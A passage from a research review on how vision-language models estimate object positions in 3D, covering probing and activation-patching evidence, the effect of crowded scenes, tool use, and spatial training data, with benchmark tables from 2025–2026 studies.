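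It therefore makes sense to solve for all the objects at once instead of one by one. No study seems to have done this for a VLM's coordinates and reported the error by object count. The closest is *CoLa3D*, which reconstructs a whole scene at once, but its larger losses in denser scenes came from separating the objects, which none of these rules addresses.

### Fixing the frame and the goal first

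Chen, Lu and colleagues, in *Geometrically-Constrained Agent for Spatial Reasoning*, require the VLM to define the question by writing down a reference frame and a goal before it calculates anything. The frame can be based on an object, a camera or the line between two objects. In one example, a fireplace faces north and the question is which way a painting faces. The model first writes that the fireplace's forward direction is north and that the goal is the painting's orientation. It then calls tools that reconstruct the room and estimate both orientations, and runs a short program that converts the painting's orientation into the fireplace's frame.

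They tested the method on MMSI-Bench, a set of four-option questions about several images, where guessing gives 25%. These are the scores for Qwen3-VL-Thinking:

- no tools: 32.6%
- tools, no fixed frame or goal: 40.1%
- tools and a reminder in the prompt to mind the frame and the goal: 41.9%
- tools, with the model writing the frame and goal first: 47.6%
- tools, with a person writing the frame and goal: 49.5%

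Writing the frame and goal down first added 7.5 points, about as much as the tools did. Chen and colleagues traced 30% of the remaining failures to a badly stated frame or goal. Since the system fails on about 52% of questions, a bad frame or goal spoils about 16% of all questions. The model therefore gets this step right more often than their estimate of about 70%, which treats a share of failures as a share of questions. Detection errors caused just 5% of the failures, including some with small or heavily hidden objects.

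The gain may not last as models improve. When Kocour and colleagues ran the same agent with Gemini 3.8 Flash, it scored 62.8% on MMSI-Bench, slightly below the 64.1% the model scored from the images alone. With their list, it reached 72.2%. They had to replace the agent's detector, which may have lowered its score. In any case, this constraint should help mostly with questions about other viewpoints, because a request for coordinates in the camera's frame already specifies its frame and its goal.

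### Letting the model call the tools

A model can also retrieve the geometry it needs instead of reading a full list. *GraFT (2026)* lets a VLM choose among geometric functions, a top-down view of the scene and selected video frames, all based on a 3D map that another program supplies. Izhac and colleagues compared the options by keeping the measurements the same and changing only how Gemini 3.1 Flash-Lite received them.

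| What the model received | VSI-Bench | MMSI-Bench |
|---|---|---|
| Images only | 55.8 | 34.3 |
| Object positions as text | 61.9 | 14.8 |
| Positions, sizes and distances as text | 61.7 | 41.4 |
| Functions to call | 71.8 | 49.2 |

Functions worked best, and positions alone did worse than guessing on MMSI-Bench. The scores are consistent with there being only 29 questions per task, so the exact gaps are uncertain. The result also comes from a small model. When given a correct list as plain text, the larger Gemini models scored above 90% on VSI-Bench, so text is not much of an obstacle for them.

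A VLM may need training before tools help it. In *LAST*, Tian, Yang and colleagues (2026) packaged a detector, a segmentation model, a depth estimator and a reconstruction model into six functions, such as one for depth and one for counting. A VLM that had not been trained to use the tools did worse when given their output as both text and marked-up images than as text alone, and its size-estimation score dropped by more than 10 points. After training to use the functions, Qwen2.5-VL-7B's average score over four benchmarks rose from 55.35 to 73.64.

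Most of that gain didn't come from the tools. Tian and colleagues trained another copy on the same data with the tool output removed.

| Benchmark | Before training | Trained without tool output | Trained with tools |
|---|---|---|---|
| CVBench | 78.27 | 83.52 | 91.17 |
| SPBench-SI | 44.87 | 63.81 | 66.76 |
| EmbSpatial | 69.70 | 78.23 | 81.00 |
| MSMU | 14.20 | 39.73 | 41.17 |

Averaged over the four, training without tools gave about four fifths of the improvement. Tian and colleagues also report that the model answered 69.69% of SPBench-SI questions correctly when its tool calls succeeded and 40.82% when they failed. This gap overstates the tools' contribution if, as is likely, the calls fail more often on hard pictures.

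The tools helped least on MSMU, where they added 1.44 points. MSMU asks for sizes and distances in real units, and is the closest of the four benchmarks to asking for coordinates. A likely reason for the small gain is that the system's depth function returns only relative depth, so it can show that the mug is nearer than the bowl but not that the mug is 2 m away.

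## Whether positions are lost in seeing or in answering

A VLM needs outside measurements only if its activations don't already contain them. Suppose it writes that a mug is 2.4 m away when the mug is at 2.0 m. Its activations may never have encoded the right distance, in which case the model needs better image features or a better input, such as a second camera. Or they may have encoded the right distance, but the model still wrote the wrong number. In that case, a better training loss or a better way of turning activations into numbers should help.

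Researchers mainly use probes and activation patching to tell whether a model loses an object's position in seeing or in answering. Both methods require access to the model's internals, so the evidence comes from open-weight models, which are weaker than the best models from Google, OpenAI and Anthropic.

### What a probe can show

A probe is a small model trained to read a property out of another model's internal activations. To build one for depth, a researcher runs a VLM on many pictures with known depths and saves the activations for each object at one place in the network. The researcher then fits a simple function to them, usually a linear one:

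Ẑ = w · h + b

Here h is the vector of activations for the mug, and w and b are the fitted weights. If Ẑ is accurate on new pictures, the activations contain the depth in an easily readable form.

Reading a property from a VLM's activations with a probe doesn't prove that the VLM uses it. The researcher fits the probe to the right answers, and the VLM's later layers may ignore the part of the vector that the probe relies on. A probe can also succeed because the property is easy to work out from the picture itself. *CueClash* (2026) gives an example, using questions about 3D relations where an obvious cue in the picture points to the wrong answer. A probe on an open model's activations got 71.2% of these right, while the model's answers got 54.8%. Probes fitted to shuffled labels averaged 49.6%, so the fitting procedure alone doesn't explain the probe's success. But a reader with no access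 to the model got 65.2%, which leaves only six points that might come from the model's own processing.

A failed probe doesn't prove that the encoder lost the information either. *Where Do Vision Language Models Fail at 3D Reasoning?* (2026) probed 14 vision encoders and recovered counts well, but rarely recovered the complete answer to a question about how colours are distributed. Its main probes read the average of all the patch vectors in each view, which discards much of the information about what is where.

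*CueClash* also reports that a probe can predict depth with an R² of 0.86 from the first activations that the language model receives, which means that the probe explains 86% of the variation in depth. The error in centimetres depends on how much the depths vary. If the depths in a set of pictures have a standard deviation of 50 cm, the typical error is about 19 cm, which is still too much for a gripper.

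### What activation patching can show

Activation patching copies activations from one run of a model into another to see what changes. A researcher first runs the model on the intact picture, then on a damaged one, for example with noise over the mug. In a third run, the researcher uses the damaged picture again but replaces the activations at one place with those from the intact run. If p is the probability of the original answer, then

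recovery = (p_patched − p_damaged) / (p_intact − p_damaged)

If the probability is 0.80 with the intact picture, 0.20 with the damaged one and 0.65 after the copying, the recovery is 0.75.

Unlike a probe, patching changes the model's behaviour, so it can show that particular activations affect the answer, though not what they represent. Copying the mug's activations restores both its identity and its position, and either could be the reason the model answers correctly again.

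### Relations that models hold but don't report

Yang, Yin and colleagues (2026) ran the broadest test in *SpatialProbe*, probing 18 open-weight VLMs with 3 to 32 billion parameters. They rendered tabletop scenes and asked multiple-choice questions about position (left or right, near or far, above or below), which way an object or one of its parts faces, and whether two blocky shapes fit together. They fitted the probes on different objects from those in the test questions.

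They read the activations at four points on the way from picture to answer. The table gives average scores on a scale where 0 is guessing and 100 is perfect.

| Where the probe reads | Position | Orientation | Fit of two shapes |
|---|---|---|---|
| Visual tokens as they enter the language model | 87.7 | 48.6 | 19.4 |
| The object's visual tokens inside the language model | 93.9 | 58.1 | 19.6 |
| The object's name in the question | 86.1 | 52.4 | 4.9 |
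| The last token before the answer | 84.5 | 54.0 | 4.3 |
| The models' own answers | 51 | 15 | 0 |

On a question with two options, a score of 84.5 means 92% correct and a score of 51 means about 76%. The probes scored up to 48 points higher than the models' answers on position and orientation. But they barely detected fit anywhere, and a more flexible probe did no better. Fine geometry therefore seems to be missing from these models' activations, while coarse position is present up to the last step.

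On above/below questions, the models seem to answer from height in the image even when their activations contain the 3D relation. They answered 90.0% of questions correctly when the higher object was also higher in the image, but only 34.8% when it wasn't. Probes of their activations were between 81% and 96% accurate in both cases.

Yang and colleagues then edited the activations to test whether the answers depend on them. When they moved the part that separates "above" from "below" towards the opposite answer, the models switched to that answer about 37 points more often than after a random edit of the same size. But erasing the part that encodes the relation reduced accuracy by at most 6.4 points more than a random edit did. So the models can use the position information but don't depend on it much.

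Other studies find similar gaps between what probes can read and what models answer. In *Sophon* (2026), probes at the language model's last layer read direction correctly 80% to 86% of the time, while the models answered 35% to 55% of the same questions correctly. In *Seeing Depth but Choosing Cues in Vision-Language Models* (2026), a probe on a Qwen model's object activations picked out the nearer object in 99.0% of rendered pictures with a misleading height cue, while the model got 42.8% right. But the encoder matters. *When VLMs Destroy What They Know* (2026) probed CLIP, an older encoder, and found that the probes did far worse on spatial relations than a word-based baseline at every layer.

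All of these results concern relations or directions. A model can represent the mug as nearer than the bowl without having a good estimate of either distance in metres, so correct relations do not rule out the first explanation, missing distance information. The probed models also perform much worse than the leading ones. On robot-planning tasks in the same study, the open-weight models succeeded 9.4% of the time on average when they chose one action at a time, while GPT-6 Astra succeeded 54.2% of the time.

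### Visible layout and hidden objects

Maheshwari, Sahu and Verma (2026) place the loss earlier, between the vision encoder and the language model, in *Do Vision–Language Models Understand 3D Scenes or Just Catalogue Objects?* They generated pictures of indoor scenes and wrote 3,034 questions about them. The questions ask what would become visible if an object vanished or turned transparent, which objects to remove to reveal another, which objects have a visible reflection, or which objects to swap to reach a given left-to-right order. Human annotators marked all the answers.

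| Model | Remove one | Remove several | Transparent | Reflections | One swap | Several swaps |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Gemini 3.1 | 44.4 | 44.2 | 43.5 | 7.0 | 96.5 | 90.0 |
| GPT-5.2 | 23.0 | 24.2 | 24.1 | 4.0 | 92.5 | 77.3 |
| Qwen3.5-VL-397B | 22.9 | 35.8 | 24.8 | 2.0 | 94.9 | 93.3 |
| Qwen3-VL-30B | 21.0 | 13.9 | 15.3 | 2.3 | 80.7 | 67.3 |
| GLM-4.6V | 14.6 | 9.1 | 11.1 | 1.7 | 77.4 | 72.3 |
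| Qwen3-VL-8B | 14.9 | 8.8 | 6.4 | 2.7 | 67.6 | 53.3 |

In less than 7% of cases, the models also proposed swaps that would make two objects collide. Maheshwari and colleagues conclude that the models can use a layout that is visible in the picture but can't infer depth order. The gap between swap questions and hidden-object questions is real, but the marking widens it. An answer about hidden objects is marked correct only if the whole list is right, so naming two of three objects scores zero, while a swap answer needs just one pair. The swap questions also depend only on horizontal order, which a model can read from the flat image.

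To find the cause, the researchers examined 163 failures of Qwen3-VL-8B on the hidden-object questions. They first measured attention, the weights that determine how much each visual token contributes when the model answers. Using an estimated depth map, they split the picture into the named object, the region at the depth where the right answer lies, and everything else. The region at the correct depth received below 5% of the attention, against about 80% for everything else, and they classed every failure as scattered attention.

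The 5% of attention on the region at the correct depth is weaker evidence than it sounds. The paper compares it with a chance level of one third, which would be right only if the three regions were the same size. But the region at the correct depth is a patch around one object, and the irrelevant region is most of the picture. If the patch holds 5% of the visual tokens, a model that spread its attention evenly would give it 5%. Even attention would also give the irrelevant region the largest share in almost any picture.

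The patching experiment has a similar problem. Maheshwari and colleagues added noise to parts of the picture, then restored the intact activations in one part of the model at a time. Recovery was close to 1 throughout the vision encoder, fell to between 0.15 and 0.30 at the mergers, which combine patches into visual tokens, and returned to 1 at the first layer of the language model. They conclude that spatial information becomes inaccessible at the mergers.

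The result can also be read another way, because Qwen3-VL has four mergers that feed the language model side by side, and restoring one leaves noise in the other three. The test also measured recovery of the model's original answer, which was wrong in all 163 cases, so it can show where the wrong answer comes from but not where a right one was lost.

The probes also suggest that the merging step is probably not where coarse position is lost. *SpatialProbe* tested 18 models, including three sizes of Qwen3-VL, and position was already readable at 87.7 from the visual tokens that come out of this step. *Probing Visual Concepts in Lightweight Vision-Language Models for Automated Driving* (2026) found a small dip at this step in two models when it probed object counts, but accuracy recovered and rose further inside the language model. The merger could still blur the fine detail needed to locate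 objects to the centimetre, but nobody seems to have tested this.

### How a model finds one object

*Mechanisms of Object Localization in Vision–Language Models* (Schaumlöffel, Vilas and Roig, 2026) traces how models produce a 2D box. The researchers tested two sizes of LLaVA-1.5 and the 8-billion-parameter InternVL3.5 on photographs that showed several objects but only one of the requested kind.

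Replacing the visual tokens covering the object with an average token cut InternVL's localization score from 72.6 to 11.3, while replacing a similar number of random tokens lowered it by about two points. Copying some of the object's tokens into the ring around it made the predicted box grow to match. The models seem to draw the box around the edge of the object's tokens, however the tokens inside are arranged. Shuffling those tokens made almost no difference to LLaVA, which supports this idea. But it cut InternVL's score to 37.7, so the newer model depends on their arrangement much more than this idea suggests.

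A probe that predicted each token's place in the image grid did well in the encoder's early layers and poorly in its last ones. Its accuracy rose again inside the language model, peaking around layer 12 or 13 in LLaVA and layer 7 in InternVL. The language model appears to reconstruct part of the position information from the fixed, row-by-row order of the visual tokens, helped by strong signals at the four corners of the image.

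They found the parts responsible with a version of patching. For 50 photographs, they made a copy with the object painted out, then ran the model on the copy while substituting in the output of one attention head at a time from the original run. Attention heads are among the units that move information between tokens. A few heads carried nearly all of the effect, mostly in layers 11 to 16 of LLaVA and 16 to 22 of InternVL. Switching off the heads most important for naming objects also damaged localization, which suggests that the model identifies an object first and locates it second. If so, a model that identifies the wrong mug will locate that mug accurately, and its answer would look like a failure of binding.

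### Retraining only the last layer

The most practical evidence for a loss in answering comes from counting. Alghisi, Roccabruna and colleagues (2025), in *[De|Re]constructing VLMs' Reasoning in Counting*, showed seven VLMs pictures of one to nine simple shapes on a black background. The best, PaliGemma 2, counted correctly 74.9% of the time. They then probed each layer of the five models that generate text. For LLaVA-OneVision, a linear probe on the last layer's activations was almost perfect. The model's output layer, which turns those activations into a choice of token, scored about 30 points lower. The other four showed the same pattern.

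Retraining only the output layer, with everything else frozen, raised accuracy on the simple shapes by 13.6 to 21.2 points. InternVL3 gained the most, rising from 52.3% to 73.5%. This is better evidence than a probe alone because the retrained model gives the answers itself.

Two results limit what this finding means for positions. On real photographs, retraining the output layer added only 4.5 points on average. Even on simple shapes, LLaVA-OneVision reached 81.1% after this retraining, well short of its probe's near-perfect accuracy. The test pictures repeat the same layouts in 24 combinations of shape and colour, so the probe may have learned to recognize layouts it had seen in another colour, whereas the retrained layer was tested on new layouts.

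Coordinates are also harder to read out than a number from one to nine, and a new output layer can't supply depth information that the activations lack. Like these probes, the regression heads described under the third explanation read a position directly from activations. They improved 3D box scores by at most a few points, which fits the view that most of the 3D error arises before the last step.

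### Do the gaps grow with the number of objects?

The main studies above locate the error in general, but they don't show where it grows as objects are added. *SpatialProbe* and the localization study don't vary the number of objects. Maheshwari and colleagues asked their image generator for 50 objects in every hidden-object scene, so they tested only one density. Alghisi and colleagues did vary the count, and accuracy fell by an average of 13.8 points with one irrelevant shape and 20.8 with nine, but they don't break down the probe's accuracy by number of objects.

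Two other studies track a probe's results alongside the model's answers as the number of objects grows, though only in 2D. In *Unveiling the Visual Counting Bottleneck in Vision-Language Models*, Pang, Hou and colleagues (2026) asked Qwen3-VL-32B to count up to 20 black stones in pictures of Go boards. Its accuracy dropped sharply above five stones and approached zero at 15. A probe that marked each visual token as stone or no stone gave a total that was off by less than 0.1 on average. The encoder therefore still represented the stones as the board filled up.

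However, Pang and colleagues made the probe's task easier by sizing each stone to fill exactly one token and having their program do the adding. The probe shows that the model's activations register every stone, but not that they contain the total.

*Grid2Matrix* (Zhang, Li and colleagues, 2026) comes closest to testing dense positions. A model sees a grid of coloured squares and must write the colour of every square as a number in a table. With three colours, guessing gets about 33% of the squares right.

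| Grid | Squares | Qwen3-VL-8B, answers | Gemini 3 Flash, answers |
|---|---|---|---|
| 4 × 4 | 16 | 71.2% | not reported |
| 12 × 12 | 144 | 35.0% | 99.2% |
| 20 × 20 | 400 | not reported | 87.8% |
| 32 × 32 | 1,024 | not reported | 38.5% |

A probe on Qwen's vision encoder still classified every square correctly at 32 × 32, where each square fills one image patch. Its accuracy fell to 72.3% at 48 × 48, where squares outnumber patches. For this model, nearly all the growth in error up to 1,024 squares therefore happens after the encoder. Qwen's accuracy also declined from left to right and from top to bottom, as if the model lost its place while writing a long answer. Because Zhang and colleagues probed the encoder before the merger, their test can't distinguish errors introduced by the merger from errors made while writing the answer.

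Gemini's results show that the number of objects at which answers break down varies widely between models. The strongest models may already lose little position information when answering in 2D, as their *BOP-Refer* results and GPT-6 Astra's boxes in crowded pictures suggest. These results don't cover depth, where those models make most of their errors.

### An experiment that would settle it

The missing test would add probes to the experiment proposed earlier, which keeps the camera and two target objects fixed while adding other objects. Researchers would fit probes for X, Y and Z on the targets' activations at several points, including just before and just after the merger and at the last token before the answer. They would then plot probe error and answer error together, in metres, for scenes with 2, 5, 10, 20 and 50 objects.

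| Probe error as objects are added | Answer error as objects are added | Likely cause |
|---|---|---|
| flat | rises | positions form but don't reach the answer |
| rises | rises about as much | the image features get worse |
| flat | flat | crowding itself does no harm, and ordinary dense scenes are harder for other reasons, such as distance |

The first result would be a reason to use spatial losses and better readout, and the second would be a reason to use finer image features or a depth sensor. Comparing the probes before and after the merger would also directly test the claim by Maheshwari and colleagues.

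Given the studies above, the probes need equal numbers of sparse and dense scenes in training, or they may fail on dense ones simply because those are unfamiliar. They should also have to beat a baseline that gets only the target's 2D box, the camera intrinsics and a typical size for that kind of object. *The Count Is There, but Misaligned* (2026) warns that when a probe on a vision encoder successfully predicts a model's mistakes, it may only be detecting crowded pictures, on which the model errs more often. Fitting the probes to true positions and comparing scenes with the same number of objects avoids this problem.

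The probes would also help to explain mix-ups between objects. If the model gives the bowl's position for the mug, but a probe on the mug's tokens gives the right position, then the model encoded the mug's position correctly and attached the wrong position to the mug in its answer.

Patching could then test whether the model uses the position the probe finds. The researchers would render each scene twice, with the mug at 2.0 m and at 2.4 m, and copy the activations at the word "mug" in the question from one run into the other. If the depth in the model's answer changes by 0.4 m with 5 objects in view but by only 0.1 m with 50, the model relies less on the stored position in dense scenes. They would have to repeat this at several layers and with different wordings, because *Knowing Isn't Always Saying* (2026) found that whether encoded positions affect the answer depends on the layer, the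 prompt and the token.

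## Whether larger models, longer reasoning and more data remove the errors

If a model's activations hold positions that its answers get wrong, more training might be enough to make the answers use them. Developers have trained VLMs on far more 2D labels than 3D ones, so on this view the errors are temporary, and more spatial data, larger models and longer reasoning should remove them. Other researchers think VLMs need something that ordinary training doesn't provide, such as a depth map, a spatial loss or a measurement tool. *3D-Aware VLMs with Implicit and Explicit Geometries* gives the usual argument for this, that pretraining on images and captions never explicitly optimizes a model to capture 3D geometry.

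Most of the evidence on either side is indirect. Many test questions are about which object is nearer or how rooms connect, and a model can answer them without estimating any position in metres. A high score also doesn't show that a model can handle crowded scenes if the test scenes hold no more objects than the training scenes did. For example, the model that Haputhanthri and colleagues trained to count directly failed beyond its training range.

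### Spatial data without a 3D encoder

Yang, Zhu and colleagues (2025), in *Visual Spatial Tuning*, argue that a VLM doesn't need a special 3D encoder if it is trained on the right data. They started from Qwen2.5-VL, which already locates objects well in 2D, and kept its architecture. They trained it on 4.1 million examples covering 19 tasks, and about 65% of the examples used a single image. The tasks included judging relative depth, estimating distances and writing nine-number 3D boxes in the camera's frame. Some examples spread the boxes over several turns of a conversation, so the model could use earlier boxes as context for later ones. They also added captions that describe each scene's layout in words, to keep the model from memorizing typical numbers.

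The first training stage used the ordinary language-modelling loss. The second taught the model to reason in writing, and the third used reinforcement learning on questions with checkable answers. The final system scored 61.2% on VSI-Bench and 34.8% on MMSI-Bench, where guessing gives 25%. Neither benchmark requires models to give positions or deliberately varies the number of objects.

The method is also less ordinary than it sounds. The depth labels came from real scans, simulators and a specialist depth model, so the 3D knowledge entered through the data instead of through an encoder. And the reward for 3D boxes in the third stage measures geometry directly:

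reward = 0.5 · (average IoU of matched boxes) + 0.5 · F1

where F1 counts a box as correct if its IoU is above 0.25. Suppose a scene has 50 objects. A model that lists all of them with an IoU of 0.3 each gets 0.65. A model that lists only three, with an IoU of 0.6 each, gets 0.36. But a model that lists all 50 with an IoU of 0.2 each gets just 0.10, because none of its boxes passes the threshold. The reward therefore favours complete lists only after the model has become fairly accurate. Before that, it can favour stopping early, which is a bad habit in a dense scene.

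Cai and colleagues make a similar argument in the VLM3 paper, calling VLMs "native 3D learners". They credit the common focal length described earlier, referring to pixels in text, and mixing and scaling up the training data. Their abstract on the model-sharing site Hugging Face reports that VLM3 matches the accuracy of expert vision models with a standard architecture and text-based training. This is evidence against the third explanation, since a loss that ignores distance evidently didn't keep the model from expert accuracy. The claim concerns overall accuracy, so it isn't evidence about crowding.

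### Five million photographs

Liang, Shen and colleagues (2026), in *HiSpatial*, show how much data can help a small model. They trained PaliGemma 2, a VLM with 3 billion parameters, on more than 2 billion question-answer pairs, which a program generated from about 5 million images containing 45 million objects. The simplest questions ask for the metric 3D coordinates of a pixel. Others ask for an object's box, the distance between two objects or the view from another position. Only about 200,000 of the images came with true 3D labels. For the rest, a specialist model, MoGe-2, estimated the geometry from the photograph.

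The table gives the percentage of correct answers to questions about sizes and distances in real units. In the last two rows, the model also received a map of 3D points, either estimated from the same photograph or taken from true measurements.

| Model and input | Object width | Object height | Direct distance | Horizontal distance | Vertical distance |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-5, photograph | 59.1 | 67.7 | 29.7 | 25.2 | 13.7 |
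| PaliGemma 2 before this training, photograph | 20.3 | 27.1 | 20.3 | 15.6 | 22.6 |
| HiSpatial, photograph | 69.9 | 85.0 | 66.9 | 71.3 | 68.9 |
| HiSpatial, photograph and estimated points | 69.2 | 85.0 | 79.7 | 86.9 | 75.5 |
| HiSpatial, photograph and true points | 70.7 | 84.2 | 83.1 | 90.2 | 79.3 |

Training on the new data raised the small model's average score from 21.2 to 72.4, while GPT-5 scored 40.5. This strongly supports the view that data can remove many of the errors. But adding points that a specialist program had estimated from the same photograph raised the model's distance scores by a further 7 to 16 and didn't improve its size scores. So even 2 billion questions hadn't taught the model to extract everything from the photograph that the program could.

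True points improved the score by only another 3 or 4 points. This seems to conflict with the Boxer experiment in *BOP-Refer*, where sensor depth helped far more than estimated depth. The two tests probably differ in how precise an answer must be. If an 8 cm object is 78 cm from the camera, a 10% error in scale shifts it by almost its own width. With the same error, an answer about the gap between two pieces of furniture may still count as correct.

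The training images contain nine objects on average, and most of the questions in the table concern one or two, so the table doesn't show how well the model would place thirty objects in one image.

### Molmo 3

In December 2026, the Allen Institute for AI (Ai2) released *Molmo 3*, a family of open VLMs that can estimate the depth at a given point in a photograph. The leading models' errors in *BOP-Refer* were mostly in depth. Ai2 trained versions with 4 and 8 billion parameters in two stages, using 22.32 million different examples in the second. It also built 11 new datasets, because existing images with 3D labels often came from narrow settings such as indoor rooms or driving. Molmo 3 outperformed Gemini 4 Argon and GPT-6 Astra in estimating depth at a point.

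The Chinese technology outlet 智东西 reports the scores in *8B模型，11项视觉能力超GPT-6 Astra，化身看猫神器* (2026). On Ai2's depth test, the 4-billion-parameter version of Molmo 3 scored 83.6 and the larger version scored 83.0, while MoGe-2 scored 63.9 and the 12-billion-parameter DepthLM scored 52.4. On a test of the distance between two points in 3D, the smaller Molmo 3 scored 77.3 and Qwen3.8-27B scored 36.3 with its reasoning mode on. Qwen is almost seven times as large, so neither size nor written reasoning made up for the difference in training.

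Label quality also mattered. Ai2 checked depth and surface labels point by point against local depth, other camera views and the output of different estimators. A model trained on the filtered labels scored 73.7 on surface orientation, 7.1 points higher than one trained with low-quality labels mixed in. A model trained on an estimator's output tends to inherit its mistakes, so the filtering may help explain how Molmo 3 beat MoGe-2, which supplied most of HiSpatial's labels.

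Molmo 3 doesn't rely on ordinary training alone, however. It marks places in the image with special tokens instead of writing pixel coordinates as text, and Ai2 found that going back to text coordinates reduced performance. It can also take a depth map as input.

Molmo 3 can output 3D boxes, but 智东西 gives no scores for them, and the depth scores are not given as errors in centimetres or broken down by object count. Still, a point-by-point tool could avoid some of the problems with dense scenes. A user could ask for the depth at each object in turn and use the pinhole relation to calculate its position, so the model would not have to write a long list. As with a depth sensor, that depth would be to the visible surface.

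### What one spatial task teaches

Training on a narrow task can produce a large gain that hardly carries over to other tasks. In *Multimodal Language Models Cannot Spot Spatial Inconsistencies*, Khangaonkar, Rad and Pirsiavash (2026) built such a task from rendered indoor scenes. They took three views of a room, erased one object from the second view and pasted in the same object as it looked in the third, which gave it a pose that couldn't occur in the second view. Models were given the first view, with a letter on each object, and the altered second view. They had to name the object that didn't fit.

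People got 84.8% right. GPT-5, the best model tested, got 34.2% with low reasoning effort, 31.4% with medium and 30.2% with high, so longer reasoning didn't help.

Khangaonkar and colleagues then fine-tuned Qwen3-VL-4B on pairs their program generated. Its accuracy on unseen rooms rose from 24.7% to 69.2%. Training on the full set of generated pairs raised scores on three other 3D tasks by only 1.5 to 2.3 points, with relative depth, for example, going from 84.7% to 86.9%. The model learned to spot the pasted object much better than it learned geometry in general.

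The study also grouped its results by the number of lettered objects, which is close to the number of objects in view. These are the percentages of correct answers before any fine-tuning.

| | 5–10 objects | 11–15 | 16–20 | 21–26 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| People | 86.5 | 86.8 | 85.6 | 78.5 |
| GPT-5, low effort | 37.0 | 35.1 | 31.7 | 31.3 |
| Gemini 2.5 Pro, medium effort | 34.1 | 33.5 | 23.6 | 23.1 |
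| Qwen3-VL-8B | 31.8 | 25.4 | 25.2 | 27.6 |
| Guessing | 12.3 | 7.9 | 5.7 | 4.1 |

GPT-5 lost 5.7 points between the sparsest and densest scenes, less than people did, and Gemini lost 11. The effect of crowding itself is probably smaller than these drops, because guessing gets harder when there are more letters to choose from. The task asks for a letter rather than a position. The fine-tuned model was trained and tested on rooms from the same collection, so the test scenes were no denser than the training scenes.

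### Floor plans from photographs

Frontier models have improved quickly on spatial tasks in 2026. Andon Labs' *Blueprint-Bench 2* gives an AI agent about 20 photographs of each of 50 apartments and asks it for a floor plan of each one. The agent can keep notes from one apartment to the next. Scores run from 0 for a random plan to 1 for a perfect one. Gemini 4 Carbon scored 0.586, the same as people, followed by Gemini 4 Argon at 0.544, Claude Opus 5.5 at 0.512 and GPT-6 Astra at 0.497. Two earlier models, Gemini 3.1 Pro and Claude Opus 4.7, scored 0.265 and 0.245. Andon Labs fitted a trend to the best scores and found that they rose by 0.04 points a month.

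Matching the human score here means less than it seems to, because that score comes from only 12 of the 50 apartments. The test also barely depends on measurement. Half of the score is the overlap between the predicted and true connections between rooms, and most of the rest depends on the numbers of rooms and doors. An agent could therefore do very well with every room the wrong size. A mirrored plan also scores the same as the correct one.

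The trend agrees with Hodan and colleagues' results in metres, where Gemini's corner-distance score more than doubled between the 3.1 and 4 generations. These gains show that the errors are shrinking fast, but not why, since the companies could have achieved them with more data, spatial rewards, larger models or a mixture of these.

### Longer reasoning, larger models and visual aids

The researchers who probed 14 vision encoders, described in the previous section, also tested the usual remedies one at a time. They showed 16 VLMs objects made of 10 to 15 coloured blocks, with each object seen from two opposite sides. The hardest question asked for the number of blocks of every colour, and an answer was correct only if every number was right. People answered 93.3% correctly, and the best model 7.2%. The human figure comes from 30 volunteers who answered one question each, 28 of them correctly.

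All-or-nothing scoring makes small errors look large, as the earlier calculation with 95% accuracy per object showed, but the individual counts in this test were also poor. For colours that were present, the 12 open-weight models got 32.5% of the counts right on average. Scores fell rapidly as more counts had to be right at once.

Asking about each colour separately gave almost the same accuracy, 33.2%, so the models failed on the individual counts, and the length of the answer wasn't the cause. This is evidence that long lists don't explain every failure with many items.

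The 3D presentation mattered much more. When the researchers drew the same blocks as separate flat tiles, the share of completely correct answers from Qwen3.5-27B rose from 3.0% to 52.4%. When they stopped penalizing confusion between gold and yellow, the scores were 6.0% in 3D and 89.8% in 2D. The flat tiles removed both the hidden blocks and the need to combine two views, so the test doesn't show which of these causes the errors.

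The remedies had mixed effects:

- **Reasoning.** Letting the open-weight models reason in writing added about 14 points on counting distinct colours but raised complete colour counts only from 0.7% to 1.0%. For Qwen3.5-27B and Gemma 4 31B, longer reasoning lowered accuracy on the total number of blocks from 37.4% to 19.8%. In 42 of 44 annotated wrong answers, the written reasoning contained a misreading of the picture.
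- **Size.** Going from 0.8 to 27 billion parameters within the Qwen3.5 family improved six of thirteen tasks by 18 to 42 points. The other seven changed by at most 6.4 points, and complete colour counts stayed close to zero.
- **Visual aids.** Drawing coordinate axes on the pictures didn't improve the colour counts.
- **Training.** Fine-tuning only the language model of Qwen3.5-27B on 800 examples raised its complete colour counts from 3.0% to 68.6%.

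The success of so little training suggests that VLMs don't need new inputs. The encoder stayed frozen, so its output must already have contained the information. A probe on the visual tokens that enter the language model recovered the complete counts for 65.0% of objects, close to the score after fine-tuning.

But the fine-tuned model didn't use its new skill consistently. When asked which colours were most common, it was right 35.0% of the time from the pictures and 74.2% of the time when given its own counts as text. Similarly, a model might write accurate coordinates for two objects and still give the wrong distance between them if it doesn't calculate the distance from those coordinates.

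These results don't cover estimates in metres, and the objects used for fine-tuning and testing had the same number of blocks. The test also left out the newest models. Its strongest proprietary models were from the generation of GPT-5 and Gemini 3.1 Pro, and Gemini 3.1 Pro scored less than half as much as Gemini 4 Carbon on floor plans.

### New inputs and tools

Extra geometric input helps models of moderate size, but only modestly. *N3D-VLM* (2025) tested a model that detects objects in 3D on 5,565 photographs covering 341 kinds of object. Adding depth as an input raised its F1 score from 9.4 to 12.8. The model also did better when it gave an object's centre in pixels rather than in camera coordinates, probably because its base model had already learned to work in pixels. Most objects were still wrong with depth input, so distance can't have been the only difficulty on such varied photographs.

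*Seeing Is Not Measuring* (2026) tested tools on questions with answers in real units. Qwen3.5-4B, a model with only 4 billion parameters, called a 3D detector, and a program calculated the answers from the boxes. With true boxes, the model's mean relative accuracy was between 0.94 and 0.97, which was 0.03 below what the tools could achieve by themselves. Without tools, it scored 0.46 on distances.

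With real detectors, the result depended on which one the model called. Compared with using no detector, WildDet3D raised the distance score to 0.74, while OVMono3D lowered it to 0.26 and Cube R-CNN to 0.32. Combining 2D detection with estimated depth also scored 0.32, because some of the depths were off by up to 10 km. Even correct information can hurt a small model. Adding the camera intrinsics to the prompt, which helped the leading models in *BOP-Refer*, lowered Qwen3.5-4B's score by 0.29.

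Tools and model strength therefore seem to depend on each other, and *Denser Input, Worse Agent* finds the same for agents that explore a scene. VLMs do worse at this than language models that get a written description, even though pictures contain more information. The paper traces the gap to two weaknesses. VLMs misjudge which way objects face, and both kinds of model's understanding of the scene becomes less accurate as they explore. Giving three frontier models specialized perception tools and an external map improved the maps every time, but it improved answers only for models above a certain level of ability. For weaker models, the tools made no difference or made the answers worse.

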